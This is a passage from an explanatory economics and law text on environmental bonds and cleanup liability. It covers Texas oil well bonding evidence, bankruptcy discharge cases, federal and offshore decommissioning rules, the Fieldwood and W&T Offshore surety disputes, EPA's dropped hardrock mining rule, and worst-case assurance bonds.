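Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by using its staggered introduction in Texas. Each operator must renew its licence every year in a month assigned by the state's oil and gas regulator, the Railroad Commission. The rule applied from an operator's first renewal after the start date, so some firms needed a bond in March 2002 and others not until February 2003. Firms could not choose their month, and those with early renewals were much like those with late ones. In September 2002, for example, Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with firms that did not yet need them, while both faced the same oil price.

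#### Who left and where the oil went

Many small firms left the industry instead of posting a bond. The table uses figures from the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* for firms that were producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
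| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest firms had annual revenue below about $27,000. The rule had no visible effect on the largest firms. Exits did not jump in the same way in Louisiana, which had no such rule, so a change in the national oil market cannot explain the pattern.

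Small firms that stayed produced less. Among the smallest four-fifths of firms, output fell by about 5 percent when the rule began to apply to them, while renewing a licence in other years had no measurable effect. Much of the lost output moved to other firms. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6 percent of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms changed operators, compared with 9 percent in the years around it. Among their most productive leases, 12.8 percent changed operators that year, compared with 3.9 percent in the years around it.

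Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower thinks it may have been costing society more than it was worth.

#### Abandoned wells and violations

Firms that left the industry abandoned a total of about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. The average number of abandoned wells per lease they had operated fell from about 0.08 to 0.025, and nearly all the improvement was among small firms.

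Violations of rules on protecting water and plugging inactive wells fell by a little under a quarter. The American Economic Association attributes this drop partly to the exit of small firms with the worst records and partly to improvement among other small firms. Large firms' violations barely changed. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69 percent, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

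Boomhower estimates that an orphaned well does about $120,000 of damage. All but $11,000 of that comes from the risk of polluting groundwater, which he values using a survey of what Texas households would pay to prevent it. Economists who distrust such surveys, as Hausman did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, will give little weight to the total.

#### How far the Texas result goes

The evidence on exits and output is stronger than the evidence on pollution, because for exits and output Boomhower could use the month when each firm's obligation began. For abandoned wells, violations and blowouts, he mostly compared Texas before and after the change, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. Violations and blowouts also fell from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before any firm had to post a bond. Firms may have been preparing to apply for bonds, but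 a House version of the same bill also required the Railroad Commission to consider a firm's past violations when setting penalties. Tougher penalties could also have changed small firms' behaviour, though that would make it harder to explain why large firms' violations did not fall.

The blowout figures are the weakest because the state's records often do not identify the operator. Boomhower could count blowouts only for Texas as a whole, so he could not check whether small firms accounted for the fall.

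His list of abandoned wells dates from 2014 and leaves out wells the state had already plugged. This omission probably does not exaggerate the improvement, because the state had had more time to plug the older abandoned wells.

The law also did not make firms plug their wells promptly. TIPRO (2023), a guide from an association of Texas oil producers, reports that orphaned wells in the state fell from about 18,000 in 2002 to 9,372 in 2016. The Permian Basin Petroleum Association, another industry group, puts the current number at about 8,500. But Texas had more than 150,000 inactive wells in 2024, up from about 100,000 in 2001, and the state plugs only about 1,300 wells a year. As with idle coal mines, it can be cheaper for an operator to keep paying for a bond than to plug the well. In 2025 the legislature passed a bill requiring operators to plug wells inactive for at least 15 years (Texas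 Tribune (2025)).

The bonds have also lost much of their value. McFarland, a Texas oil and gas lawyer, notes that the legislature last revised the amounts in 1991. The 2001 law required more firms to post bonds but did not raise the amounts.

### Cleanup duties in bankruptcy

A bond pays out even if the operator is bankrupt. Without one, bankruptcy law determines whether the state can still make the operator clean up. A company that reorganises in bankruptcy usually pays its creditors part of what it owes and discharges (is released from) the rest. If a duty to clean up counts as a debt, the company can discharge that too.

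In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a cleanup duty can be a debt that is dischargeable in bankruptcy. William Kovacs had run Chem-Dyne, the company whose waste site was the subject of the leading decision on joint and several liability. He agreed to clean up the site but did not, and a court appointed a receiver to take over his property. By then the state wanted only money from him, so the Court let him discharge the obligation. It added that anyone in possession of the site still had to obey environmental law.

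The next year, the Court limited what a bankrupt company can leave behind. The trustee who manages the company's property can normally abandon anything that costs more to keep than it is worth. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), which involved waste oil contaminated with PCBs, five of the nine justices held that a trustee may not abandon property if doing so violates a state law that protects the public from an identified hazard.

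Lower courts have applied this reasoning to wells. DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms Are Leaving a Multi-billion* (2020) describes a case in which the owner had sold its valuable wells and tried to abandon the others. The court held that the trustee had "an inescapable obligation to plug the unproductive wells". But the trustee can spend only what the company has left. Plugging costs generally rank ahead of ordinary debts in bankruptcy, though a bank with a mortgage on the good wells can still take their value first. Texas law gives the state's claim for environmental costs priority over lenders' claims.

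*United States v. Apex Oil* (2009) made cleanup duties harder to discharge in bankruptcy. Apex went through bankruptcy in the 1980s, and the government later ordered it to clean up oil contamination under Hartford, Illinois, at an estimated cost of $150 million. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Apex still had to do the work. The law the government used let it demand a cleanup but not a payment, so the duty was not a debt that bankruptcy could discharge.

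In *Bankruptcy Claim Dischargeability and Public Externalities*, law professor Michael Ohlrogge compared plants that this ruling affected with plants elsewhere. He found that the affected plants began to treat, recycle or safely dispose of more of their hazardous chemicals. This suggests that companies consider what bankruptcy would let them escape, even when bankruptcy is only a possibility. But the ruling directly covered only three states, and it came during a recession that hit Midwestern factories hard, so other changes in the region could have affected the result.

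*Apex Oil* matters most for companies that survive bankruptcy. A company that shuts down for good does not need a discharge, because nobody is left to do the work. The important question then is who gets its remaining money.

In 2019, Canada's Supreme Court ruled by five votes to two that Redwater Energy, a small Alberta oil company, had to use its assets to pay for plugging its old wells before its creditors received anything. Redwater owed its main lender about C$5 million. Its receiver had wanted to sell the 17 most productive wells to repay the loan and leave the rest to the province's orphan well fund.

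This gives lenders a reason to check how many old wells a borrower has. A lender can lose the money it lent, but it does not itself have to pay for the cleanup, which is what lenders feared after *Fleet Factors*. The ruling cannot help much if the company has already sold its good wells or never had any.

### The federal increase and the plan to reverse it

In April 2024 BLM raised its minimum bonds to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of a company's federal leases in a state. Government auditors had warned repeatedly that the old amounts gave companies too little reason to clean up. BLM also stopped accepting nationwide bonds, which had let a company cover all its federal wells for as little as $150,000. Half a million dollars would still plug only seven average wells, so the company with 100 wells in Wyoming would have to guarantee 7 percent of its cleanup costs, up from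 0.4 percent.

Many operators have never had to meet the new minimums. Those with existing statewide bonds had until June 2026 to increase them, but the Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* moved the deadline to 22 June 2027, the same date as for lease bonds.

In June 2026 the agency proposed going back to $10,000 and $25,000. Bureau of Land Management (2026) says that high bonds tie up money companies could spend on drilling, and that small operators may be unable to get them. It estimates that the full package, which also includes cheaper lease applications, would save $6.13 million to $12.2 million a year. It also estimates that lower bonds could delay the restoration of orphaned wells by 1,440 to 2,400 days a year, which must be a total across many wells. BLM did not put a dollar value on that delay.

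There are about 91,000 wells capable of production on federal land, so the savings are $67 to $134 per well each year. At $71,000 to plug each well, taxpayers would lose more than the industry saves if the change left them with about 170 extra wells to plug each year, fewer than one in every 500. At the lower estimate of savings, 90 extra wells would be enough.

BLM says it can still demand larger bonds where it sees a risk. Since it tightened its policy, it has aimed to review every bond at least once every five years, and it requires full bonds from operators with more than half their wells idle. The full-bond requirement is a safeguard, but it has the same weakness as Wyoming's order to the coal company Alpha, because an operator with mostly idle wells may no longer be able to get a bond. BLM admits that lower minimums could make operators less likely to clean up their sites.

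Critics interviewed in *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease* (Llanes, 2026) say the proposal would move cleanup costs to taxpayers. *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* (Bolster, 2026) reports that some Wyoming ranchers also object to the proposal. The comment period closed on 24 August 2026.

### Do higher bonds cause abandonment?

Small operators argue that larger bonds can lead to more orphaned wells. Watts Up With That?'s *Federal Oil and Gas Well Bonding* (2026), an article on a blog opposed to most climate policy, says that some operators have been unable to cope with higher state requirements and that this can make abandonment worse. In July 2002, more than 20 Texas legislators warned that "marginal wells will be prematurely plugged or abandoned" (Oil & Gas Journal's *TIPRO, TRC at odds over independents' bond requirements*).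 A year later, the head of a Texas producers' group said the bonds were pushing many small operators "over the edge" (Lawson's *TAEP's Mills trying to bring stability to Texas independents*, 2003).

Small operators did leave, as predicted, and abandonment probably rose for a while. Small firms that left during the changeover abandoned wells at about the same rate per lease as those that had left earlier, but more of them left. If abandoned wells rose in proportion to departures, the law caused perhaps 100 to 150 extra orphaned wells in its first year. After that, firms abandoned about 13 fewer wells a month, so that drop would have offset the increase within about a year.

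Many of those wells were likely to end up with the state anyway. Tony Garza, a state railroad commissioner, pointed out that the 116 operators asking for an exception in July 2002 produced only 0.14 percent of the state's oil, and that many low-producing operators would never earn enough to plug their wells. Firms that could get a bond often took over wells that were still worth running.

But the new federal minimums are a much bigger burden than the Texas bonds were. Sureties often ask small firms for collateral. If a firm with revenue of $27,000 a year had to put up the full amount, it would have needed about a year's revenue for the smallest Texas bond and more than five years' revenue for a $150,000 federal one. Oil prices have risen since then, but some firms that could have posted the Texas bond would still be unable to post the federal one, including some that would have plugged their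 wells.

The objection is strongest for old wells, because their owners have already spent most of what the wells earned and may lose little by abandoning them. It is much weaker for new wells, because a company that cannot find $150,000 of security before it drills is unlikely to have the money to plug the well when the oil runs out. If the requirement stops that company from drilling, it prevents a well that would probably have been orphaned.

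## Offshore platforms: cleanup duties that return to earlier owners

A large company that sells an old well on land can often leave the plugging cost to a buyer that will never pay it. In federal waters, that cost can come back to the seller. When production ends, the companies that hold an offshore lease must plug the wells and remove the platform and pipelines, a job known as decommissioning. If they cannot pay for it, the government can order former owners to do the work, even if they sold the lease decades earlier. (Liability for oil spills is a separate matter.)

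Suppose Company A builds a platform and drills a well, which together will cost $20 million to decommission. It sells the lease to Company B, which drills another well that will cost $10 million to decommission, and B later sells everything to Company C. If C goes bankrupt, the government can make B do all $30 million of the work, but it can make A do only the $20 million of work on the platform and first well, which existed when A sold. If C had partners in the lease, each of them is liable for the full $30 million.

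Like Superfund, this system can make one company pay for another's failure. But an offshore seller knows about the liability when it sells, so it can look for a solvent buyer or ask for security. The seller gains nothing by passing an old platform to a company that will be bankrupt before the cleanup is due if the seller must then pay for the cleanup itself.

### Fieldwood

In 2013 Apache, a large oil company, sold its shallow-water business in the Gulf of Mexico to Fieldwood Energy for $3.75 billion. Fieldwood, a new company backed by private equity, also took on the decommissioning obligations, which Apache valued at about $1.5 billion. Apache would still be liable if Fieldwood failed, so it obtained security, including bonds and letters of credit.

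Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2018, shed some of its debt, and went bankrupt again in August 2020. In June 2021 a judge in Houston approved a plan to break it up. Its lenders took the best deepwater fields through a new company. The old Apache properties went to a separate company, GOM Shelf, which was supposed to use income from their remaining production to pay for decommissioning. Apache agreed to lend it up to $400 million if that income fell short. Fieldwood abandoned many of its other leases, leaving co-owners, former owners and sureties responsible for decommissioning there.

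By September 2021, GOM Shelf had told Apache that it could not pay for some of the work, and the government ordered Apache to do it. Apache told investors that it expected to owe about $1.2 billion and to recover about $740 million of that from its security. It recorded a loss of $446 million and further losses in the next two years.

The sureties tried to avoid paying. Several appealed the plan, which had cut off some of their rights to recover the money from Fieldwood. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that they were too late, because they had not obtained an order stopping the sale of the good fields before it closed. In 2023 four sureties had sued Apache to stop it from drawing on the bonds and letters of credit. They failed to get an injunction, and Apache drew on the letters of credit.

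Predecessor liability spared taxpayers most of this bill. Apache had chosen its buyer, knew the platforms well and had asked for security, but the security covered only about three-fifths of what Apache expected to owe in 2021.

### The size of the problem

Fieldwood was one of many failures. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM, 2026) counts more than 30 bankruptcies among offshore leaseholders since 2009. Bankruptcies have become less frequent since 2019, but the losses have recently grown because some of the properties had no former owner to take over the cleanup. As on land, large companies often sell ageing fields to smaller ones.

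BOEM estimates that decommissioning everything now in federal waters will cost $35 billion to $41 billion over several decades. In 2015 GAO found that bonds and other assurance covered less than 8 percent of an estimated $38.2 billion in decommissioning costs. Coverage was this low mainly because the government had excused many companies from providing more.

Much of the other 92 percent belonged to companies that could easily pay. BOEM now counts only $9.67 billion of liabilities where no current owner has a strong credit rating, and the dispute over the rules is mostly about who should guarantee that amount.

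### The 2024 rule and the 2026 proposal

Every leaseholder must post a basic bond, and BOEM can demand more from companies that might not be able to pay. Until 2024 it judged them on five criteria, including how long they had been in business. The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes nearly a decade of back-and-forth over how strict the government should be.

The Biden administration tightened the requirements through BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2024). The Interior Department said at the time that taxpayers would have to pay if companies did not. In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed to reverse much of the rule.

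| | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating that excuses a company from extra assurance | BBB− or higher | BB− or higher |
| Does a strong former owner excuse the current one? | No | Yes, for work that the former owner is also liable for |
| Cost estimate that sets the amount | P70 | P50 |
| Oil and gas reserves that excuse a company | Worth at least three times the decommissioning cost | The same, but using the lower cost estimate |
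| Suspending a demand during an appeal | The company must post a bond for the full amount | No bond needed |
| Effect on total assurance | $6.9 billion more, as estimated in 2024 | $6.2 billion less |

BOEM's updated estimate is that the 2024 rule would require $7.0 billion. The proposal would reduce that by $6.2 billion, to about $800 million.

#### Credit ratings

BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating, and BB− is three steps below it. Between 1981 and 2024, an average of 0.21 percent of companies rated BBB− defaulted within a year, compared with 0.87 percent of those rated BB−.

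This change affects only about $327 million of liabilities. BOEM estimates that it would add $1.6 million a year in expected defaults and save companies $13.7 million a year in premiums. The lower threshold looks reasonable on those figures, but a one-year default rate measures the risk well only if BOEM can get a bond from a company after its rating drops. Coal regulators found that companies in trouble often could not provide one.

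#### P50 and P70

The government bases its cost estimates on what companies have reported spending on earlier cleanups. A P50 estimate has a 50 percent chance of covering the full cost of a cleanup, and a P70 estimate has a 70 percent chance. Across all facilities, the P50 estimates total $35 billion and the P70 estimates total $41 billion.

BOEM prefers P50 partly because many small operators, who benefit from a lower figure, said it was closest to their own estimates. A bond set at P50 will be too small about half the time, and money left over from one company's bond cannot pay for another's platform. Cost overruns are also likely to be larger than savings. A job with a P50 estimate of $10 million might run $20 million over if a storm has toppled the platform, but it cannot come in more than $10 million under. If so, the P50 estimates will add up to less than the likely total cost.

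The company still owes the full cost under either estimate, which helps only if it, or a former owner, can pay.

### Should a strong former owner excuse a weak current one?

Under the proposal, counting former owners by itself would remove 81 percent of the assurance that the 2024 rule requires, compared with 5 percent for the credit ratings and 3 percent for the cost estimates. Small companies would gain most, since they owe about 96 percent of the assurance under the 2024 rule.

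BOEM argues that when a financially strong former owner exists, a bond protects that owner rather than the taxpayer. In the earlier example, if A is rich and C fails, A will pay for its $20 million of work, and a bond from C would only reduce A's bill. A could have asked for its own security when it sold, as Apache did, and BOEM says sellers now often require bonds or trust funds. If the government also demands a bond, C may have to pay for the same protection twice.

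This is a good argument when the former owner chose the current one. It is weaker in a longer chain, where A sold to B and B then chose C as the next buyer. If B has little money, it will lose little when C fails, because the government will turn to A for most of the work. B can therefore sell to whoever offers the most. If BOEM excuses C from a bond because A is financially strong, C can also offer more for the platform. A bears the risk of a sale that it did not arrange and may not have been able to stop.

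Relying on a former owner's credit also worsens the current owner's incentives. The company pays no premium and no surety checks its finances, so it can spend the money it will later need for decommissioning on drilling or dividends. BOEM asked the public whether the proposal would increase this risk.

Companies don't need a general exemption to avoid paying for two bonds, because a single bond can name both the government and a former owner, and either can claim on it. BOEM can already accept such bonds, and the proposal would list them explicitly.

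Under the proposal, BOEM could still demand assurance from a weak company where there is no former owner to call on, including for wells and platforms the company added after its predecessor sold. The proposal therefore covers the properties that have caused the recent losses, but the protection depends on BOEM making the demands. By March 2026, it had not yet required companies to provide the assurance due under the 2024 rule.

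Former owners can also weaken financially before cleanup, since some of the work is decades away. A rating of BB− would be enough for a former owner to excuse the current one. About $259 million of liabilities would depend on former or current co-owners that are themselves small companies.

BOEM expects the added risk to taxpayers to be minimal, which is plausible where the former owner is a major oil company. But the proposal's largest change is to rely on former owners, and BOEM has not quantified the risk of doing so. It says it will try to in the final rule.

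Comments on the proposed rule closed on 15 May 2026, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, and no final rule seems to have appeared since. The Independent Petroleum Association of America and six other groups want BOEM to finalize the proposal quickly, with minor changes. The 2024 rule remains law until BOEM does so. Several states and industry groups sued to block the 2024 rule in June of that year, but the court has paused the case at both sides' request while the government reconsiders the rule.

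In July 2026 the government also merged BOEM with the bureau that enforces decommissioning. The two had been separate since the reforms that followed the Deepwater Horizon spill, and critics cited in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) said the merger undid those reforms.

### W&T Offshore and its sureties

W&T Offshore is a Houston company that produces oil and gas in the Gulf. In its accounts, it reported having $463.3 million of surety bonds at the end of 2024, mostly related to decommissioning, and paying $7.5 million for them that year, or about 1.6 percent of their value.

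During 2024, several of W&T's sureties demanded collateral. Endurance and Lexon, two related insurers, had issued about $55 million of bonds and wanted about the same amount in cash, even though W&T had finished some of the work and BOEM had cancelled a $13.1 million bond. U.S. Fire and Applied Surety Underwriters also wanted cash for the full value of their bonds, $93.5 million and $11.3 million respectively. U.S. Specialty asked for $23 million against $111 million of bonds, and Philadelphia Indemnity wanted $71 million. The demands totaled about $254.7 million, more than half the value of all W&T's bonds.

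W&T sued Endurance and Lexon in August 2024, and three other sureties then went to court to enforce their demands. W&T said that it had paid its premiums and that its finances had not materially changed, and it accused the sureties of colluding in violation of antitrust law. Endurance and Lexon replied that the only issue was whether their contract with W&T entitled them to collateral, according to a court filing quoted by The Texas Lawbook.

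Sureties can make such demands at about the same time without colluding. W&T must keep its bonds in place until it has plugged the wells and cleared the sites, so a worried surety cannot leave, but it can protect itself by getting collateral. Cash that W&T gives to one surety is no longer available to the others, so each has a reason to ask before the rest do, much as depositors hurry to withdraw money from a bank they think may fail. The sureties had also seen what could happen when an offshore company collapsed, and one of them, Philadelphia Indemnity, was among the four that sued Apache over Fieldwood.

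W&T announced in June 2025 that it had settled with two of its largest sureties. According to W&T Offshore's *W&T Announces Settlement Agreement with Majority of Surety Providers* (2025), the sureties withdrew their demands and agreed not to raise premiums on existing bonds until the end of 2026. They also agreed not to ask for collateral during that period in most circumstances.

Two other sureties asked the court for an injunction requiring W&T to post collateral while the case continued. According to W&T Offshore's *W&T Announces Positive Court Finding Regarding Remaining Surety Provider Claims* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended denying the request because the sureties had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without the collateral. The district judge agreed in March 2026, so W&T did not have to post about $105 million, according to Martínez's *Oil Co. Needn't Give $105M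 To Bond Insurers, Judge Rules* (2026). Neither decision settled whether the contracts entitle the sureties to collateral.

Supporters of bonds hope that sureties will watch companies closely, and these sureties did react when they thought their risk had grown. But they asked for cash collateral after they had issued the bonds, and W&T warned that paying it could leave the company short of money. Asking for collateral late can make a company more likely to fail. A surety would do more good by asking before it issues the bond, when the company can still decide not to buy another old platform.

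The dispute also makes the cost of the 2024 rule harder to estimate. BOEM assumes that companies would pay $567 million a year for $7.0 billion of assurance, a rate of about 8 percent. It wants to remove $6.2 billion of assurance and expects this to save companies $508 million a year. At the 1.6 percent that W&T paid in 2024, the saving would be about $100 million a year. New bonds for weak companies would probably cost more than W&T's old ones, and collateral would add to the expense, so the true figure may lie between these two estimates.

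W&T has also been liable as a predecessor. In 2024 it spent $16.4 million decommissioning properties it no longer owned, after later owners or former partners had gone bankrupt. BOEM counts W&T as a guarantor of old platforms, but the company may be struggling to guarantee the cleanup of those it still owns.

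## Hardrock mines: bonds for uncertain harm and the rule EPA dropped

An offshore platform will certainly have to be removed one day, and a regulator can estimate the cost from earlier removals. It is harder to set the size of a bond for harm that may never happen.

Colorado got this badly wrong at Summitville, a gold mine that the Canadian company Galactic Resources ran from the mid-1980s. The mine used cyanide heap leaching, in which cyanide solution trickles through crushed ore piled on a lined pad and dissolves the gold. Pollution leaked into the Alamosa River, killing fish and endangering farms that irrigated with the water, according to High Country News' *Summitville an expensive lesson*. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Summitville Mine, Colorado* describes a 17-mile dead zone. State regulators had considered closing the mine, but an inspector later testified that there was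 concern the operator would then walk away and leave them with a problem they could not afford. Galactic went bankrupt in late 1992 and abandoned the mine.

The bond for Galactic's mine was $4.7 million. The Northern Miner's *Cleanup costs to $60m* reports early cleanup estimates of $50 million to $60 million. EPA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements Under CERCLA Section 108(b) for Classes of Facilities* (2018) reports that by 2011 the agency had spent $226 million, or 48 times the bond, and had reached settlements worth about $49 million. That left the public with about $177 million of the bill. Galactic did not cause all of it, since some of the money went on acid water from mining that began in 1890.

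The mine's water permit assumed that the leaching process would discharge nothing, based on a mistaken calculation that more water would evaporate from the site than would fall as rain and snow. Whoever set the bond probably also assumed that there would be no contaminated water to treat. A bond based on a mine's closure plan may be accurate if the plan works but almost useless if it fails.

### Section 108(b)

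Hardrock mines produce metals such as gold and copper, and other minerals such as phosphate, but not coal. They have no national bonding law like the 1977 Act for coal mines. The Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service require bonds for mines on federal land, and states have their own rules. In 1986 EPA decided not to apply the federal hazardous waste rules, which include financial assurance requirements, to most waste from extracting ore.

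Congress had already given EPA a way to fill such gaps in Section 108(b) of the 1980 Superfund law. The section requires the agency to make classes of facilities show that they could pay for future releases of hazardous substances, in an amount "consistent with the degree and duration of risk". EPA had three years to name the industries it would start with, and could not issue rules before December 1985.

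EPA did not choose an industry until July 2009, when it chose hardrock mining. By then environmental groups had sued, and a federal court in California had ordered it to choose. Five years later it still had not proposed a rule, so several of the groups sued again. In January 2016 the D.C. Circuit approved a timetable that the two sides had agreed on, with a proposal due by 1 December 2016 and a final decision a year later. EPA could still decide not to adopt a rule.

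### The 2017 formula

EPA published its proposal on 11 January 2017, nine days before Donald Trump became president. The agency had considered requiring the same fixed sum from every mine, which would have been too high for safe mines and too low for dangerous ones. It had also considered studying each site separately, which would have been more accurate but works best after a release, when engineers know what they have to clean up.

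EPA instead chose a formula that assumed a mine would need a Superfund cleanup. The formula used figures from existing restoration plans to estimate the cost of each part of the work, such as dealing with an open pit. It then added $550,000 for health studies and a percentage for natural resource damages. A company could reduce the total by showing that it had good controls.

The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy compared the formula's results with actual costs at six mines. At one, dealing with an open pit had cost $77,000, but the formula would have required $197.9 million. At another, the formula estimated $69 million for running and maintaining the site in the interim, but the actual cost was more than $96 million. EPA conceded that any formula that used so little information about each site would be very imprecise.

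### Had permits already made the risk small?

In February 2018 EPA published its decision not to issue a rule. It argued mainly that modern permits and state and federal bonds had made another Summitville unlikely. Superfund had spent about $4 billion at hardrock mines, but the great majority went toward damage from older practices, many of them now illegal.

The agency had some good evidence. In 2011 the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service reported that they had approved 3,344 mining plans since 1990 and that none of the sites had been added to the National Priorities List. Nevada, which has about a quarter of the mines the rule would have covered, had not had a taxpayer-funded cleanup since its own rules took effect in 1991.

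Montana's Golden Sunlight gold mine also supported EPA's argument. In 1993, state-required monitoring found a leak from the mine's tailings, the waste left after processing ore, and the owner repaired it. Montana reviews mine bonds at least every five years, and in 2017 it raised Golden Sunlight's bond from $112 million to $147 million.

But a mine that opened in 2005 may still have been making money in 2011, so nobody had yet tested whether its bond was large enough. The losses were also very uneven. EPA studied 27 mines with releases and found records of its own spending at only eight. By 2011 it had spent about $328 million on those eight, more than two-thirds of it at Summitville. When one mine can cost so much, a long run without a disaster is weak evidence that the average cost will stay low. Six of the eight had operated after federal rules prohibited discharges from cyanide leaching,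 and EPA admitted that regulation "does not always prevent releases".

EPA replied that states learn from their failures. Colorado began requiring assurance based on each site's conditions after Summitville. Montana banned most new open-pit gold and silver mines that use cyanide leaching after the mining company Pegasus Gold went bankrupt in 1998. South Carolina tightened its bonding rules in 1992, too late to make much difference at the Barite Hill gold mine, whose owner went bankrupt and abandoned it in 1999. These changes probably keep the same failures from recurring, but they do much less to prevent new kinds.

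Opponents of the decision said state bonds had gaps. Earthworks, writing for 35 environmental groups, argued that most state and federal bonds did not cover spills or the collapse of tailings dams. The Idaho Conservation League said Idaho could not require bonds for polluted groundwater or for treating water indefinitely. EPA answered that owners were paying for most releases at working mines. That suggests solvent owners usually pay, but the groups were worried about owners who could not pay.

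#### Costs and savings

EPA had estimated that the rule would cost mining companies $111 million to $171 million a year and save the government only $15 million to $15.5 million. That comparison overstates the case against the rule. Most of the companies' cost would have been income for the financial firms that sold the assurance, so EPA put the net cost to society at $30 million to $44 million. The savings figure included only cleanup bills that would have moved from the government to the companies, and left out any harm that the rule might have prevented.

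The savings also depended on an assumption that 7.5 percent of facilities would default, apparently over the forecast's full 34 years. That is about 0.2 percent a year, roughly the default rate of companies with a BBB− credit rating. This seems low for an industry that depends on metal prices. If defaults were three times as common, the government would save about $46 million a year.

#### State bonds at risk

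A better argument against the rule was that it might displace state mine bonds. Under another part of the Superfund law, a company that provides assurance under the federal law does not have to provide any more under state law for the same liability. EPA had said that its rule would leave state bonds in place, but if the courts had disagreed, federal assurance set by an inaccurate formula could have replaced state bonds that regulators had based on detailed knowledge of each site.

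### Would anyone have sold the cover?

Superfund lets people with a claim sue the guarantor directly. Insurers, banks and sureties told EPA that this conflicted with normal commercial law and practice and would discourage them from offering guarantees. A 2016 EPA study requested by Congress had already found significant uncertainty about whether mining companies could get guarantees. The American Exploration and Mining Association added that guarantors would want cash collateral, which would leave companies with less money for restoring land.

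Shipowners' insurers had made a similar objection to direct claims in 1994, and new guarantors replaced them within months. The mining industry and its insurers may also have been too pessimistic. But a ship's guarantor could usually rely on a mutual insurer to pay most claims first. A mine's guarantor might have had only the mining company to rely on, and could have faced claims over slow leaks long after the company was gone. EPA dropped the proposal before the market had to respond.

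### The court ruling and the position in 2026

Environmental groups challenged the decision, arguing that "risk" in section 108(b) had to include danger to health and the environment. EPA had read it as the risk that taxpayers would have to pay for a cleanup. On 19 July 2019 the D.C. Circuit found the word ambiguous and EPA's reading reasonable, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019). The court also held that the section did not require EPA to issue a rule for this industry, according to Justia's *Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler* (2019). The Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, but it left earlier rulings like this one in place.

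EPA's reading treats assurance mainly as a way to pay for cleanups and gives less weight to its effect on how careful companies are.

In November 2020 EPA also decided against rules for the electric power, petroleum and coal products, and chemical industries. The Biden administration reviewed all these decisions, and EPA concluded that they were sound. For mines, EPA preferred the recommendations of a 2023 report, led by the Interior Department, on strengthening financial assurance on public land. On its web page *Superfund Financial Responsibility*, last updated in February 2025, EPA states that "no further action is necessary". That position seems unchanged as of late 2026, which would mean that section 108(b) has produced no requirements in 46 years.

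### A deposit for the worst case

Economists had meanwhile proposed a different way to set a bond when nobody knows how likely the harm is. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, considered activities with no precedent. A firm starting such an activity has little reason to look for hidden dangers, such as the birth defects that the drug thalidomide caused, because those dangers do not yet have a market price.

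In 1990 Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed a bond to cover uncertain environmental harm. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, explain how it would work. The firm pays for known damage as it happens. It also deposits a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause. The deposit earns interest, and the firm gets parts of it back as it proves that the worst has not happened or would be less serious than feared. If there is damage, the deposit pays for repairs and possibly compensation.

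Suppose a company wants to try a new way of extracting metal, and the worst credible outcome is $100 million of damage. The table leaves out interest on the deposit.

| Year | What happens | Refund | Left on deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The company deposits $100 million | None | $100 million |
| End of year 2 | A study proves that polluted water cannot reach a nearby town, so the worst case falls to $60 million | $40 million | $60 million |
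| End of year 5 | The mine closes after a leak that costs $10 million to clean up, and the company proves that no other harm is possible | $50 million | Nothing, after $10 million for the cleanup |

The company loses $10 million for the damage it caused, plus the cost of tying up its money. If it borrows at 9 percent and the deposit earns 4 percent, tying up the money costs $5 million a year for two years and $3 million a year for the next three, or $19 million in total. Without the study, this would have cost $25 million. The company would therefore be willing to pay up to about $6 million for the study, even if nobody required it.

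The scheme's main attraction is that the regulator has to estimate how bad the harm could be but not how likely it is, and the company has a reason to find out more. The 2017 formula was similar in that it started from the presumption that a mine would need a cleanup and let the company prove otherwise, but it was meant to cover a typical cleanup cost rather than the worst case.

Ignoring probability is also a serious weakness. If one project has a 1 in 10 chance each year of doing $100 million of damage and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected harm is $10 million a year from the first and $10,000 from the second. Yet both companies have to deposit $100 million, at a cost of $5 million a year. If the second project earned $4 million a year, it would not go ahead, even though its earnings would far exceed its expected harm.

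### Objections to worst-case bonds

In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991) drew on research about workers who post a bond that they lose if they shirk. They identified three limits to environmental bonds: moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions.

The most obvious problem is that many companies with a safe project could not find $100 million for a deposit. Costanza and Cornwell expected tying up the money to cost little on average, since the deposit earns interest. They accepted that the bond would favour large companies, but thought that a firm unable to cover its possible damage should not pass the risk to the public. Small firms could share the burden through an association or switch to safer methods.

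Their first answer conflicts with their claim that the bond would push companies to reduce uncertainty as quickly as possible. If tying up money costs a company almost nothing, it gains little by getting the money back three years early. The company would still want to prove its case eventually, but it would have less reason to hurry.

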